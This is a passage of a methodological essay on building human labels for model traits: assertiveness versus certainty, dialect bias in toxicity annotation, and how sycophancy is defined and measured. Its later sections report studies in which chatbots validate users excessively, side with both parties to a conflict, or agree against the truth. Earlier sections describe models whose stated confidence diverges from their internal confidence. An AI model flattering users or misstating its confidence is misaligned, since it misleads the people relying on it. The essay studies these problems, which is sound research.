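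*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reuses the coders' instruction almost word for word as a prompt for a model judge, but adds a rule that gives the top score to responses that dodge the question. It then checks the judge's scores against the human ratings in this dataset. Even if the two agree well, both could be partly measuring clarity.

### What an agreement of 0.70 means

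Ghafouri and colleagues report agreement as the correlation between each coder's scores and the average score. The correlation ranges from 0.50 to 0.81 across the 14 coders, with a mean of 0.70. The paper doesn't say how many coders rated each text or whether the average includes the coder's own score, and how good the agreement is depends on both.

If it does, part of the correlation is the coder agreeing with themselves. Suppose k coders rate every text, their scores are equally spread, and every pair of coders correlates ρ. Then a coder's correlation with the average is

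r = √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k).

If three coders all rate at random, ρ is 0 but r is still √(1/3) ≈ 0.58. If the average leaves out the coder's own score, the formula becomes r = ρ√(m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)), where m = k − 1 is the number of other coders. With r set to the reported mean, the two formulas give very different values of ρ. A developer would train on the averaged score, so the last column gives its reliability, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula, kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

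| Coders per text | Average includes own score | Correlation between two coders (ρ) | Reliability of the averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Yes | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 14 | No | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 3 | No | 0.64 | 0.84 |

There is little evidence about which row applies. Fourteen ratings for each of 800 texts would be 11,200 ratings, a lot of work for a small team. Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, built steering vectors from a public 645-text version of the dataset, and Tsujimura also worked on the original paper. They describe the scores as expert ratings that secondary raters verified, which suggests fewer than 14 ratings per text. But the third row, the bleakest case, is a bit less likely because it implies that the weakest of the 14 coders did slightly worse than chance.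 A coder who rated at random alongside two ordinary coders would correlate about 0.54 with an average that included their own score, and the weakest coder's correlation was only 0.50.

Pei and Jurgens reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 on certainty, with two or more annotators per finding. They trained annotators for an hour, kept those who agreed well with a set of reference answers, and ran two practice rounds for the overall score. Their annotators also rated only one kind of text. Coders who rate five kinds can agree just because they all hear persuasive essays as more assertive than news comments, so a developer should compute agreement separately within each source.

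### Testing on a source the model has not seen

Developers usually test a model on a randomly chosen part of the data that they set aside. When the dataset mixes several sources, the training set contains similar texts from the same source as each test text, so a model can do well by learning each source's average rating. In a held-out-source test, the developer trains on four sources and tests on the fifth, so those averages don't help.

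Ghafouri and colleagues ran both tests. On a random split, their best model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned (trained further) on ratings rounded to one decimal place, had less than half the error of earlier methods. The held-out-source errors were less flattering:

| Model | Persuasion | Science | Fact-checks | News comments | Reddit | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and Jurgens's original model | 1.91 | 0.83 | 1.56 | 1.92 | 2.31 | 1.71 |
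| The same, fine-tuned on four sources | 2.60 | 2.08 | 1.29 | 1.54 | 4.26 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o, instruction only | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.16 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on four sources | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.08 |

The best model's mean error is 37% below that of Pei and Jurgens's original model, so the improvement is smaller when the test source is new. Pei and Jurgens trained the original model on their own findings, so its 0.83 on science is not a held-out result. Fine-tuning that model on the other sources made it worse on three of the five, most of all on Reddit. It may have learned cues specific to the training sources. But the model is small and accepts only short texts, and a few hundred examples may have been too few.

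Whether 1.08 is a good score depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues computed their "standardized" mean squared error. Standardising a set of numbers means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If both predictions and ratings are standardised within the test source, each has a variance of 1, and the average squared difference is 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between them. An error of 1.08 would then mean r = 0.46, and an error of 2 would mean no correlation. If only the ratings are standardised, a model that always predicts the mean rating gets an error of 1, so 1.08 is slightly worse than predicting the mean.

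The first formula gives a maximum error of 4, at a correlation of −1, so it can't apply to at least the 4.26 on Reddit. Tsujimura and Tagade ran a similar held-out-source test on standardised ratings, and their average error fell from 61.11 to 1.94 during training. An error of 61 is only possible if they left the predictions on their original scale, so guessing the mean would have scored about 1, which is better than the trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues may have done the same. However, they say they standardised "to normalize outputs across models", which suggests that they rescaled the predictions too, perhaps with means and standard deviations taken from all five sources together. In that case, errors could exceed 4 and there would be no simple way to convert them to correlations.

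A model with an error near 1 can still rank texts well, because squared error also includes mistakes in the overall level. A model that ranked every Reddit argument perfectly but scored each one a standard deviation too high would have an error of exactly 1. Ranking usually matters more for a probe or steering vector, so a correlation within each held-out source would be more useful.

Unreliable ratings also limit how low the error can go. If the averaged scores have a reliability of 0.49, even a perfect measure of the trait would correlate with them at no more than √0.49 = 0.70, and the first formula would give it an error of 0.6. At a reliability of 0.92, the lowest possible error is about 0.08. Without the missing detail about the coders, we can't tell whether 1.08 is fairly close to the best possible result or far from it.

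### The survey of 467 people

To test the best model on new raters, Ghafouri and colleagues surveyed 467 people in the United States. GPT-4 had judged political claims true or false and explained each verdict. GPT-4o then wrote a less assertive and a more assertive version of each explanation, with about the same length and the same evidence. Each participant rated four explanations from 0 to 10, which gave 1,868 ratings. This design controls topic and length much better than the dataset does.

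The Spearman correlation (which compares rankings) between the model's predictions and the human ratings was 0.59 across all the explanations. It was 0.40 within the original explanations, 0.37 within the more assertive versions and 0.05 within the less assertive versions. The published p-values imply about 82 explanations at each level of assertiveness, or seven to eight ratings per explanation.

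Some drop is inevitable. The overall figure includes the large differences that the rewriting created, and within one level there is less variation left to predict. The standard formula for restricted range shows how much this can explain. If u is the spread of predictions within a level divided by their overall spread, the correlation within that level should be

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

The formula uses Pearson correlations, which were 0.55 overall, 0.40 within the original explanations, 0.35 within the more assertive ones and 0.04 within the less assertive ones. For restricted range alone to explain the lower correlations, u would have to be about 0.65 for the original explanations and 0.57 for the more assertive ones, which are both plausible. For the less assertive ones it would have to be 0.06, meaning that the model gave almost all of them the same score. But with only 82 texts,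 the true correlation could be as high as 0.26, which would require a u of only 0.40. Restricted range probably can't account for the result alone, but it could in combination with chance.

A real failure of measurement is also plausible. The prompt for the less assertive versions had GPT-4o write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. That can produce hedges, vagueness or rambling, and a definition that mixes confidence with clarity leaves it unclear how to rank them. The training texts may also have included too few heavily hedged passages. Such passages are probably rare in arguments written to persuade, which make up much of the dataset, and Ghafouri and colleagues sampled at random, whereas Pei and Jurgens sought them out.

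Some of the model's scores in the paper's appendix look wrong. An explanation that proclaims an "undeniable truth" and accuses opposing politicians of ignorance or deceit scored 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. A long numbered list of reasons why a hospital cost is hard to estimate scored 0.68. An explanation that insists Donald Trump "did indeed" make a certain suggestion scored 0.0. Unless these are misprints, the model's scores reflect something other than confident wording, which in the second case may well be the formal, orderly layout.

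Register may also have inflated the overall 0.59. GPT-4o was told to write the more assertive versions like "a confident CEO addressing your company", so participants and the scoring model could both have reacted to business jargon. The survey is decent evidence that the model can tell the three versions apart, and there is some evidence that it ranks texts within the two most assertive versions. There is no evidence yet that it can rank hedged texts, which matters to a developer who wants a chatbot to distinguish "probably" from "I'm guessing".

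### Persuasiveness and certainty

Assertive writing and persuasive writing overlap, and the dataset makes them hard to separate. Two of its five sources come from research on persuasion, and the Reddit texts are all arguments that succeeded. Tsujimura and Tagade note that some studies of people link assertiveness to certainty and others to persuasion. A discriminant test would need persuasiveness ratings for the same texts, but Ghafouri and colleagues left persuasiveness to future work. They also cite evidence that people choosing between answers give assertiveness too much weight relative to factual accuracy, so the distinction matters for reward models too.

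Ghafouri and colleagues compared assertiveness with certainty, or how confident the model is in its own verdict. The two had a Spearman correlation of only 0.3 for explanations of political claims and 0.05 in the survey sample. They interpret this as miscalibration, meaning that a model's tone is a poor guide to its confidence.

The survey figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two-thirds of the explanations in the survey were rewrites that GPT-4o had made more or less assertive regardless of the model's certainty. Among the original explanations, the correlation was 0.14.

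The certainty scale may be a bigger problem. When Ghafouri and colleagues check the accuracy of their certainty scores, they treat each score as the probability that the claim is true, and elsewhere they expect undecided explanations to cluster around the middle of the scale. A score of 0.03 would then mean that the model is almost sure the claim is false, so it should sound assertive. Yet they present an explanation with a certainty of 0.03 and an assertiveness of 0.68 as miscalibrated. If they used the same scale for the correlations, even a perfectly calibrated model could show a correlation near zero, because it would sound assertive at both ends of the scale and hesitant in the middle. They would need to correlate assertiveness with the certainty score's distance from 0.5 instead.

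Newer studies using other methods also support the distinction between assertiveness and certainty. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions often report higher confidence than other models, but with larger gaps between reported and internal confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model uses each hedge consistently. For each hedge, such as "I think", they collected the sentences in which a model used it. They estimated the model's confidence in each sentence by asking the question again several times and counting how many of the new answers didn't contradict the sentence, then averaged these estimates. For GPT-5, a hedge's average from one dataset differed from the model's confidence in new sentences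 from the same dataset by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in sentences from a different dataset by 0.26.

A developer who trains a control on assertiveness ratings shouldn't call it a certainty control, because the same hedge can express quite different levels of confidence when the topic or type of question changes. Liu and Cohan note that people's use of hedges also varies between cultures, languages and contexts. Two coders from different backgrounds may therefore read different amounts of confidence into the same sentence.

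## Choosing and briefing annotators: toxicity and dialect

Annotators labelling toxicity can disagree about whether a text attacks anyone. In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports scores for both sentences from Perspective API, a toxicity-rating service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The AAE sentence scored 95% for toxicity and the other 6%. Perspective's model was trained on human labels, and the annotators may have mistaken the dialect for rudeness, which would be a labelling confound. Or the word "ass" may have appeared mostly in real insults in the training texts, which would be a sampling confound.

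### The question, the annotators and the vote

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Jigsaw's annotation scheme let annotators apply either half of this definition alone. Affectionate swearing between friends could count as toxic because it sounds rude, even if nobody would leave over it. Jigsaw also never documented who the annotators were.

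Researchers who build their own datasets usually start from Twitter. Harmful posts make up at most 3% of tweets, according to Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, so most creators search for offensive words before anyone labels anything. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, describe five such datasets:

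| Dataset | Source of the tweets | Annotators | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism and racism (2016) | Search for 17 hateful terms | The two creators, with an outside reviewer | Racism, sexism, neither |
| Activist labels (2016) | The same collection | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Racism, sexism, both, neither |
| Offensive language (2017) | Search for terms in Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate-speech terms | US crowdworkers, at least three per tweet | Hate speech, offensive, neither |
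| Harassment (2017) | Search for ten keywords and phrases | The creators | Harassment or not |
| Abusive language (2018) | Random sample, plus negative tweets with Hatebase terms | Crowdworkers, five per tweet | Hateful, abusive, spam, normal |

Crowdworkers on the offensive-language dataset were told to judge the whole tweet and its likely context, not particular words, however offensive. This rule is sensible, but it only helps workers who can recognise a friendly context. On the abusive-language dataset, 48% of the workers were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues note that its creators did not consider whether this affected the labels.

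Researchers then usually take the majority vote as the final label, which hides any disagreement, as it did for the forum reply scored 2, 1 and 2.

### Dialect and toxic labels

The datasets don't record an author's dialect, so researchers estimate it. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the usual estimator from 59.2 million tweets with location data. They looked up the racial makeup of the census block group (typically 600 to 3,000 people) that each tweet came from, and averaged it over each user's tweets. Their model assigns every word in a tweet to one of four vocabularies, associated with Black, white, Hispanic and Asian populations. A word is more likely to be assigned to a vocabulary if it is common in that vocabulary, and if the vocabulary fits the tweet's other words and the user's neighbourhoods. The tweet's African-American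 English (AAE) score is the share of its words assigned to the vocabulary associated with Black populations.

Blodgett and colleagues checked the result against known features of AAE. The spelling "iont", for "I don't", was 931 times as likely in the African-American-aligned vocabulary as in the others. Habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in tweets by that vocabulary's users as in tweets by users of the white-aligned one.

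Sap and colleagues applied this estimator to the two crowdsourced datasets. In the offensive-language dataset, a tweet's AAE probability correlated 0.42 with the label "offensive" and −0.41 with "neither", but only −0.06 with "hate speech". In the abusive-language dataset, it correlated 0.36 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful". They then trained a classifier on each dataset and counted false positives, which were tweets that the classifier labelled toxic but the annotators did not.

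| Training data | False positive | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | "Offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Abusive language | "Abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy hid the problem, since the first classifier was right on 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones. It wrongly flagged 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets but made errors on only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, so at most about 12% of the AAE test tweets (5.7/46.3) were non-offensive. The Hatebase search had evidently collected AAE tweets that almost all contained words annotators found offensive. The classifier therefore had few examples of ordinary AAE to learn from, which suggests that the sampling contributed to the problem as well as the annotators.

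The errors of the classifier trained on the offensive-language dataset carried over to new text. On tweets by people who had reported their own race, it gave tweets by African American authors an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors. A probe fitted to the same labels could learn the same association, and a steering vector meant to reduce toxicity could also push a model away from African American English.

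Davidson and colleagues looked for the pattern in all five datasets. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each dataset and applied each classifier to 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote AAE-like language and 14.5 million by users of white-aligned language.

| Training data | Predicted label | AAE-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism and racism | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
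| Sexism and racism | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Activist labels | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Offensive language | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Offensive language | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Harassment | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Abusive language | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Abusive language | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Davidson and colleagues suggest that activists may be as prone to bias as crowdworkers, since the classifier trained on the activists' labels shows a ratio of 2.0. This inference is weak because the activists labelled tweets from the same keyword collection as the first dataset. Sap and colleagues note that two users wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in that dataset. A classifier trained on such tweets may mostly learn how those two people write, regardless of who labels them.

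### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap and colleagues tested the annotators directly by varying the briefing for the same tweets. They drew a sample of 1,351 tweets, stratified by dialect and label, from the two crowdsourced datasets and collected five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. The 110 workers in the control condition saw only the tweet. The 143 in the dialect condition also saw its estimated dialect, and the 81 in the race condition also saw the author's likely race. All workers answered yes, maybe or no when asked whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The means below are for AAE tweets and count "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

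| Condition | Offensive to anyone: "yes" | Mean | Offensive to me: "yes" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.5% | 0.55 | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 0.44 | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| Race | 30.1% | 0.44 | 18.0% | 0.25 |

Every drop from the control condition was statistically significant except the one from 0.33 to 0.30. The p-values are probably too small, though, because each worker rated dozens of tweets and the paper doesn't mention adjusting for that.

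The experiment is good evidence that part of the problem lies in annotation. However, besides identifying the dialect, the briefing told workers that certain words, including one spelling of the n-word and the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people say them. Workers could have applied that rule without thinking about dialect. A cleaner design would give one group only the dialect label and another only the word rule. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

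A lower rating is not always better, because the briefing could also lead workers to excuse a real insult in AAE. The experiment had no independent standard that would reveal such errors. The paper reports the effect only for AAE tweets, so it is unclear whether the briefing made workers more lenient in general.

The wording of the question affected the answers more than the briefing did. In the control condition, asking about offence to "anyone" rather than "you" raised the share of "yes" answers by 15.6 percentage points, while the race briefing lowered it by 12.4 points at most. Annotators who consider whether a text might offend anyone at all will flag a lot of harmless text.

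### What annotators' beliefs explain

If some annotators overrate the toxicity of AAE because of prejudice, a developer could screen them out. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested how closely annotators' ratings follow their beliefs. In its first study, 641 people in the United States, 85% of them white and 13% Black, rated 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five were AAE posts chosen to contain no vulgar language, five were anti-Black, and five were vulgar but otherwise harmless.

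Participants also completed seven scales measuring support for the freedom to speak offensively, belief that hate speech does harm, racist beliefs, traditionalism, language purism (the view that there is one correct form of English), empathy and altruism. The racist-beliefs scale covered denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

For the AAE posts, racist beliefs correlated 0.089 with ratings of racism, and conservative politics correlated 0.076, which fell just short of significance. No belief or identity correlated significantly with ratings of these posts' offensiveness. For the anti-Black posts, by contrast, racist beliefs correlated −0.51 with ratings of offensiveness.

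Annotators' scores on the racist beliefs scale have a correlation of 0.089 with how racist they rate the AAE posts, which explains 0.8% of the variance. An annotator one standard deviation above average on the scale would rate these posts only 0.09 standard deviations more racist, so screening out such annotators would barely change the labels. Screening would matter much more for anti-Black posts, where the same scale explains 26% of the variance in offensiveness ratings.

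These small correlations compare annotators with one another on the same posts, so they would not show a bias that everyone shares. If all 641 people had added one point to their rating of every AAE post, the correlations would be the same. The 0.42 correlation that Sap, Card and colleagues found is across tweets. It could come from a shared misreading of AAE or from the choice of tweets, but it is unlikely to come mainly from a few prejudiced annotators.

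The second study had 173 participants and 571 posts, including 270 in AAE, some of them vulgar. Each post got two ratings from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black participants. Conservatives rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive (a coefficient of 0.14) and more racist (0.21). The coefficient for racism was 0.47 for AAE posts that contained the n-word spelled with a final "-a". Beliefs may therefore matter more for the disputed vocabulary than for AAE in general. This study measured each belief with a single question, which tends to weaken associations.

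Black and white participants in the first study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts (a difference of 0.14 standard deviations). With only about 83 Black participants, a true difference of up to roughly 0.37 is plausible.

### Identity terms and topic

Topic can distort toxicity scores even when dialect plays no part. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" got high toxicity scores. The training data came from Wikipedia discussion pages, where words for some identities appeared disproportionately in toxic comments.

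Suppose that in a set of 1,000 comments, 100 are toxic, including 30 of the 50 that contain the word "gay". Then 60% of comments with the word are toxic, compared with 7% of those without it. A classifier trained on this set will reasonably predict "toxic" when a short sentence contains the word and few other clues. Every label may be correct, so better annotators would not help. Adding 150 harmless comments that contain the word would lower the toxic share of comments with the word from 60% to 15%.

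Dixon and colleagues measured the bias with artificial sentences, which can isolate a single word but are less varied than real ones. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) added a large test set of real comments in which crowdworkers had marked references to identity.

The sexism and racism dataset has a similar fault. Most of its sexist tweets concern an Australian television show and most of its racist ones are anti-Muslim, so a classifier can learn to detect mentions of the show and of Islam instead of sexism and racism.

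Topic could also explain some of the apparent dialect effect if AAE speakers discuss different things. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, reduced this problem by comparing YouTube reviews of the same acclaimed films. Perspective and the open classifier Detoxify still gave higher scores to sentences with expressions from an AAE dictionary, but the gap was smaller than on Twitter and negligible for Detoxify.

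### Location, swearing and context

The dialect estimates rely on census figures for the places people tweet from, which Blogett and colleagues call a rough proxy. Sap, Card and colleagues avoid this problem by also comparing users who reported their own race. That comparison gave a ratio of 1.5, smaller than the ratio of about two they found with estimated dialect. But race is also an imperfect proxy for dialect, since many African Americans don't write AAE on Twitter. AAE speakers could check the estimates more directly by identifying the dialect of a sample of tweets by hand.

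Swearing raises a more serious objection, because the estimator infers dialect from vocabulary. Altered spellings such as "bxtch" and "axx" are among the words it associates most strongly with AAE. A tweet that contains one gets a higher AAE score and is more likely to be labelled offensive, so the scores and labels would correlate even if annotators ignored dialect.

Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, raise this possibility about their own study of the abusive-language dataset. They sorted its vocabulary into 30 clusters, two of which were strongly linked to abuse. One was casual cursing, which made up more than half of the expected content of a tweet with an AAE probability of 80%. The other mixed angry insults with pornography and was less common in AAE tweets. Most of the other clusters had little to do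 with dialect, so the link between AAE and abuse in this dataset comes largely from casual cursing.

Davidson and colleagues held swearing constant by comparing only tweets that contained the same word, either "b*tch" or the n-word with a final "-a", and concluded that the disparities tend to persist. This is only partly true for the two largest datasets. Among tweets with "b*tch", the classifier trained on the abusive-language dataset called 7.4% of AAE-aligned tweets hateful, against 2.7% of white-aligned ones. But it called nearly all the rest abusive, so more than 99% of both groups got a toxic label. Nearly all tweets with the other word also got a toxic label, though there the white-aligned ones were more often called hateful. With either word present, dialect could make almost no difference to whether a tweet was labelled toxic. The classifier trained on activist labels still showed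 a difference, calling 35% of AAE-aligned and 29% of white-aligned tweets with "b*tch" sexist.

Another approach is to exclude swearing. Resende and colleagues repeated their analysis without utterances containing any of 363 swear words, and the results hardly changed. However, their measure of AAE is questionable. In their interview data, white speakers from Ohio used 0.97 dictionary expressions per sentence and Black speakers used 0.96, so the dictionary must include many expressions that are common in other dialects.

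Minimal pairs are the best answer to this objection. Resende and colleagues give one without swearing. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24, while Detoxify scored them at 0.03 and 0.76. A single pair proves little, and the classifiers may simply react to odd spelling. A fuller test would cross dialect with swearing, as in these invented sentences:

| | No swearing | Swearing |
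|---|---|---|
| Mainstream English | "He's always working late." | "He's always working so damn late." |
| AAE | "He be working late." | "He be working so damn late." |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of dialect, and comparing the columns gives the effect of swearing. AAE speakers would need to confirm that the sentences in each column mean the same thing.

Even a perfect pair leaves out who is speaking to whom. HateCheck, a 2021 set of test sentences, includes the same slur in an attack and in an expression of affection. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) note in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that four classifiers correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but almost all harmless profanity. To test how much the speaker matters to annotators, researchers can show them the same post with randomly varied information about the author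 and audience. Sap, Card and colleagues took a step in this direction with their race condition. Garg and colleagues warn that such information can also trigger annotators' prejudices. If the final classifier receives only the text, it can't use what the annotators knew about the speaker.

The importance of the swearing objection depends on the definition of toxicity. If toxicity just means "contains rude language", many of the high toxicity labels given to AAE are correct, and "profanity" would be a better name for the trait. If it requires an insult or something that drives people away, friendly swearing is a false positive whether annotators reacted to the grammar or to the words. There is strong evidence that classifiers over-score harmless AAE, but much less evidence that annotators penalise its grammar when no disputed word is present.

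### Whose votes to count

A majority vote can cancel out the knowledge of the only annotator who understands a post. Suppose that 60% of people who don't know AAE would call a certain post toxic, but only 20% of those who do. With five annotators, the chance of a toxic majority label is:

| Annotators who know AAE | Chance of a "toxic" label |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 68% |
| 1 of 5 | 54% |
| 5 of 5 | 6% |

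Adding one informed annotator helps a little, but the others will usually outvote them. A developer could instead send posts that look like AAE to a panel of people who all know the dialect.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues consider majority votes inadequate for toxicity and suggest modelling how ratings vary with annotators' identities or beliefs. In the example, separate labels for each group would preserve the 60% and the 20%, so the developer could see that the post is disputed and by whom. Separate labels require many more ratings. With two Black annotators per post, as in their second study, one person changing their mind moves the group's yes-or-no average by 50 percentage points. A probe can predict one score per group, but a developer who wants to steer a model away from toxicity still has to choose whose judgement to follow.

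Annotator groups also need to be defined by what causes the disagreement. The lack of a clear difference between Black and white participants suggests that recruiting by race is not enough. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues recommend including people who speak AAE or understand that its markers are not inherently toxic. A developer could check this with a short comprehension test, such as asking whether "he be working late" describes a habit or a single evening. None of these studies compared people who know AAE with people who don't on the same posts, so it is still unknown how much recruitment would change the labels. Recruiting dialect speakers and keeping every individual vote is still the safest choice, because the developer can merge votes later but can't recover them from a majority label.

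### Toxicity classifiers in 2026

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will stay active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate.

Perspective's judgements will continue to affect research after the tool is gone. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training text. Such filters remove AAE disproportionately, and an evaluation with the same tool cannot reveal the loss. The scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a well-known benchmark with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can keep studying its errors.

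The alternatives also have problems. Detoxify was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and according to its documentation it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two language models with downloadable weights, take a written definition of harm as part of their input. A developer could therefore give them the kind of briefing that Sap, Card and colleagues gave crowdworkers, but as Hartmann and colleagues point out, the result then depends on who writes the definition.

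Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the online-safety company Tuteliq, tested how well five open moderation systems ranked harmful messages above similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. The tests did not compare dialects of English, and for AAE the paper relies on the studies from 2019 to 2022. Developers should therefore test any of the newer systems on matched AAE and mainstream sentences before labelling data with it.

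## Testing whether labels separate one trait from another: sycophancy

After collecting labels, a developer can check whether they separate the named trait from related ones. For toxicity, the related trait that caused problems was profanity. Sycophancy has several related traits, including agreement, enthusiasm and empathy, and a good chatbot needs some of each. If the labels don't distinguish flattery from kindness, a developer who uses them to reduce flattery may reduce kindness too.

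### Agreeing against the truth, or protecting a self-image

Researchers first defined sycophancy by comparing a model's answer with the user's stated view. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Perez and colleagues (2023), who studied models that repeat a user's views, and to Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2024), who studied answers that match the user's beliefs at the expense of truth. If a user writes "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia" and the model agrees, an answer key is enough to show the error, so nobody has to rate the reply for sycophancy.

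Sycophancy can't be measured against an answer key when a user asks, for example, whether they treated a friend badly. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain. The paper measures four behaviours: validating the user's feelings, giving vague advice, accepting a doubtful premise, and siding with whichever party to a moral conflict is asking.

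People labelled only a small part of this data directly. GPT-4o gives each reply a yes-or-no label for the first three behaviours, and three expert annotators checked 450 examples, 150 per behaviour. After a pilot round in which the annotators discussed disagreements, the kappa among them was at least 0.70, and the kappa between their majority vote and GPT-4o was at least 0.65. Internet users supplied the rest of the human judgement. Their replies to requests for advice serve as a baseline, and readers' verdicts on the Reddit forum Am I The Asshole serve as labels for which posters were in the wrong.

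A model's score is its rate of a behaviour minus the human rate. On general advice questions, models validated the user in 72% of replies and people in 22%, for a score of 50 points. Part of that gap may come from length and register. The human replies that Cheng and colleagues print are mostly short and blunt, and a longer reply has more chances to contain a validating phrase.

The moral measure does not need this baseline. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, and used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other party's side. In 48% of the pairs, on average, models told both parties that they were in the right. Unusual moral views might lead a model to side with the wrong person, but they would not explain why it sided with both.

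Validation is harder to separate from empathy. Cheng and colleagues' *Social Sycophancy* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, defines emotional validation as language that reassures the user and provides empathy without critique. One of its sycophantic examples tells a person worried about an unanswered text message that the anxiety is "completely understandable". An EPITOME annotator could credit the same sentence as an interpretation of the person's feelings. The definition itself counts some empathy as sycophancy, so more careful annotation would not remove the overlap. The 2026 version stresses that validation is sometimes appropriate, but a yes-or-no label doesn't record whether it was.

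The choice of definition can reverse a model's sycophancy ranking. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether models give in to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 descriptions of chatbot behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to 3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, while that of the average was 0.960. The average was so reliable because the panel was large. Starting from 0.184, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.960 for the average of 106 raters, but 0.40 for the average of three, a more usual number for a labelling project.

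The low figure probably exaggerates the disagreement. Before calculating it, Ye and colleagues reversed the scores for behaviours opposite to sycophancy, such as correcting a user's error. This moved the averages for the 24 behaviours closer together and left less variation for the experts to agree on. Still, the survey shows that the concept becomes unclear for subtle behaviours that concern the user as a person. Experts gave similar ratings to open and subtle ways of favouring a user's opinion (averages of 1.13 and 1.20). For behaviours concerning the user as a person, they rated open forms such as unwarranted praise at 1.15, but subtle ones such as a deferential tone or withheld criticism at 0.14, which is almost neutral.

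### Building the Social Sycophancy Scale

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) examined which of these behaviours go together in people's judgements, using a standard procedure from psychology that developers could apply to any trait. Across three studies, 877 people each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated statements about the chatbot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

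Rehani and colleagues collected themes from earlier research and five dictionaries, and settled on nine, including agreement, hedging, inauthenticity, flattery and excitement. They wrote 30 statements to cover these themes.

In Study 1, 291 people rated chatbots on all 30 statements. Rehani and colleagues used exploratory factor analysis to find a few hidden variables, called factors, that would explain why some ratings rise and fall together. With only one factor, a standardised rating is x = λF + e, where F is the factor, e is everything specific to that statement, and the loading λ is how closely the statement follows the factor. They kept statements with a loading above 0.60 on one factor and no loading above 0.30 on any other.

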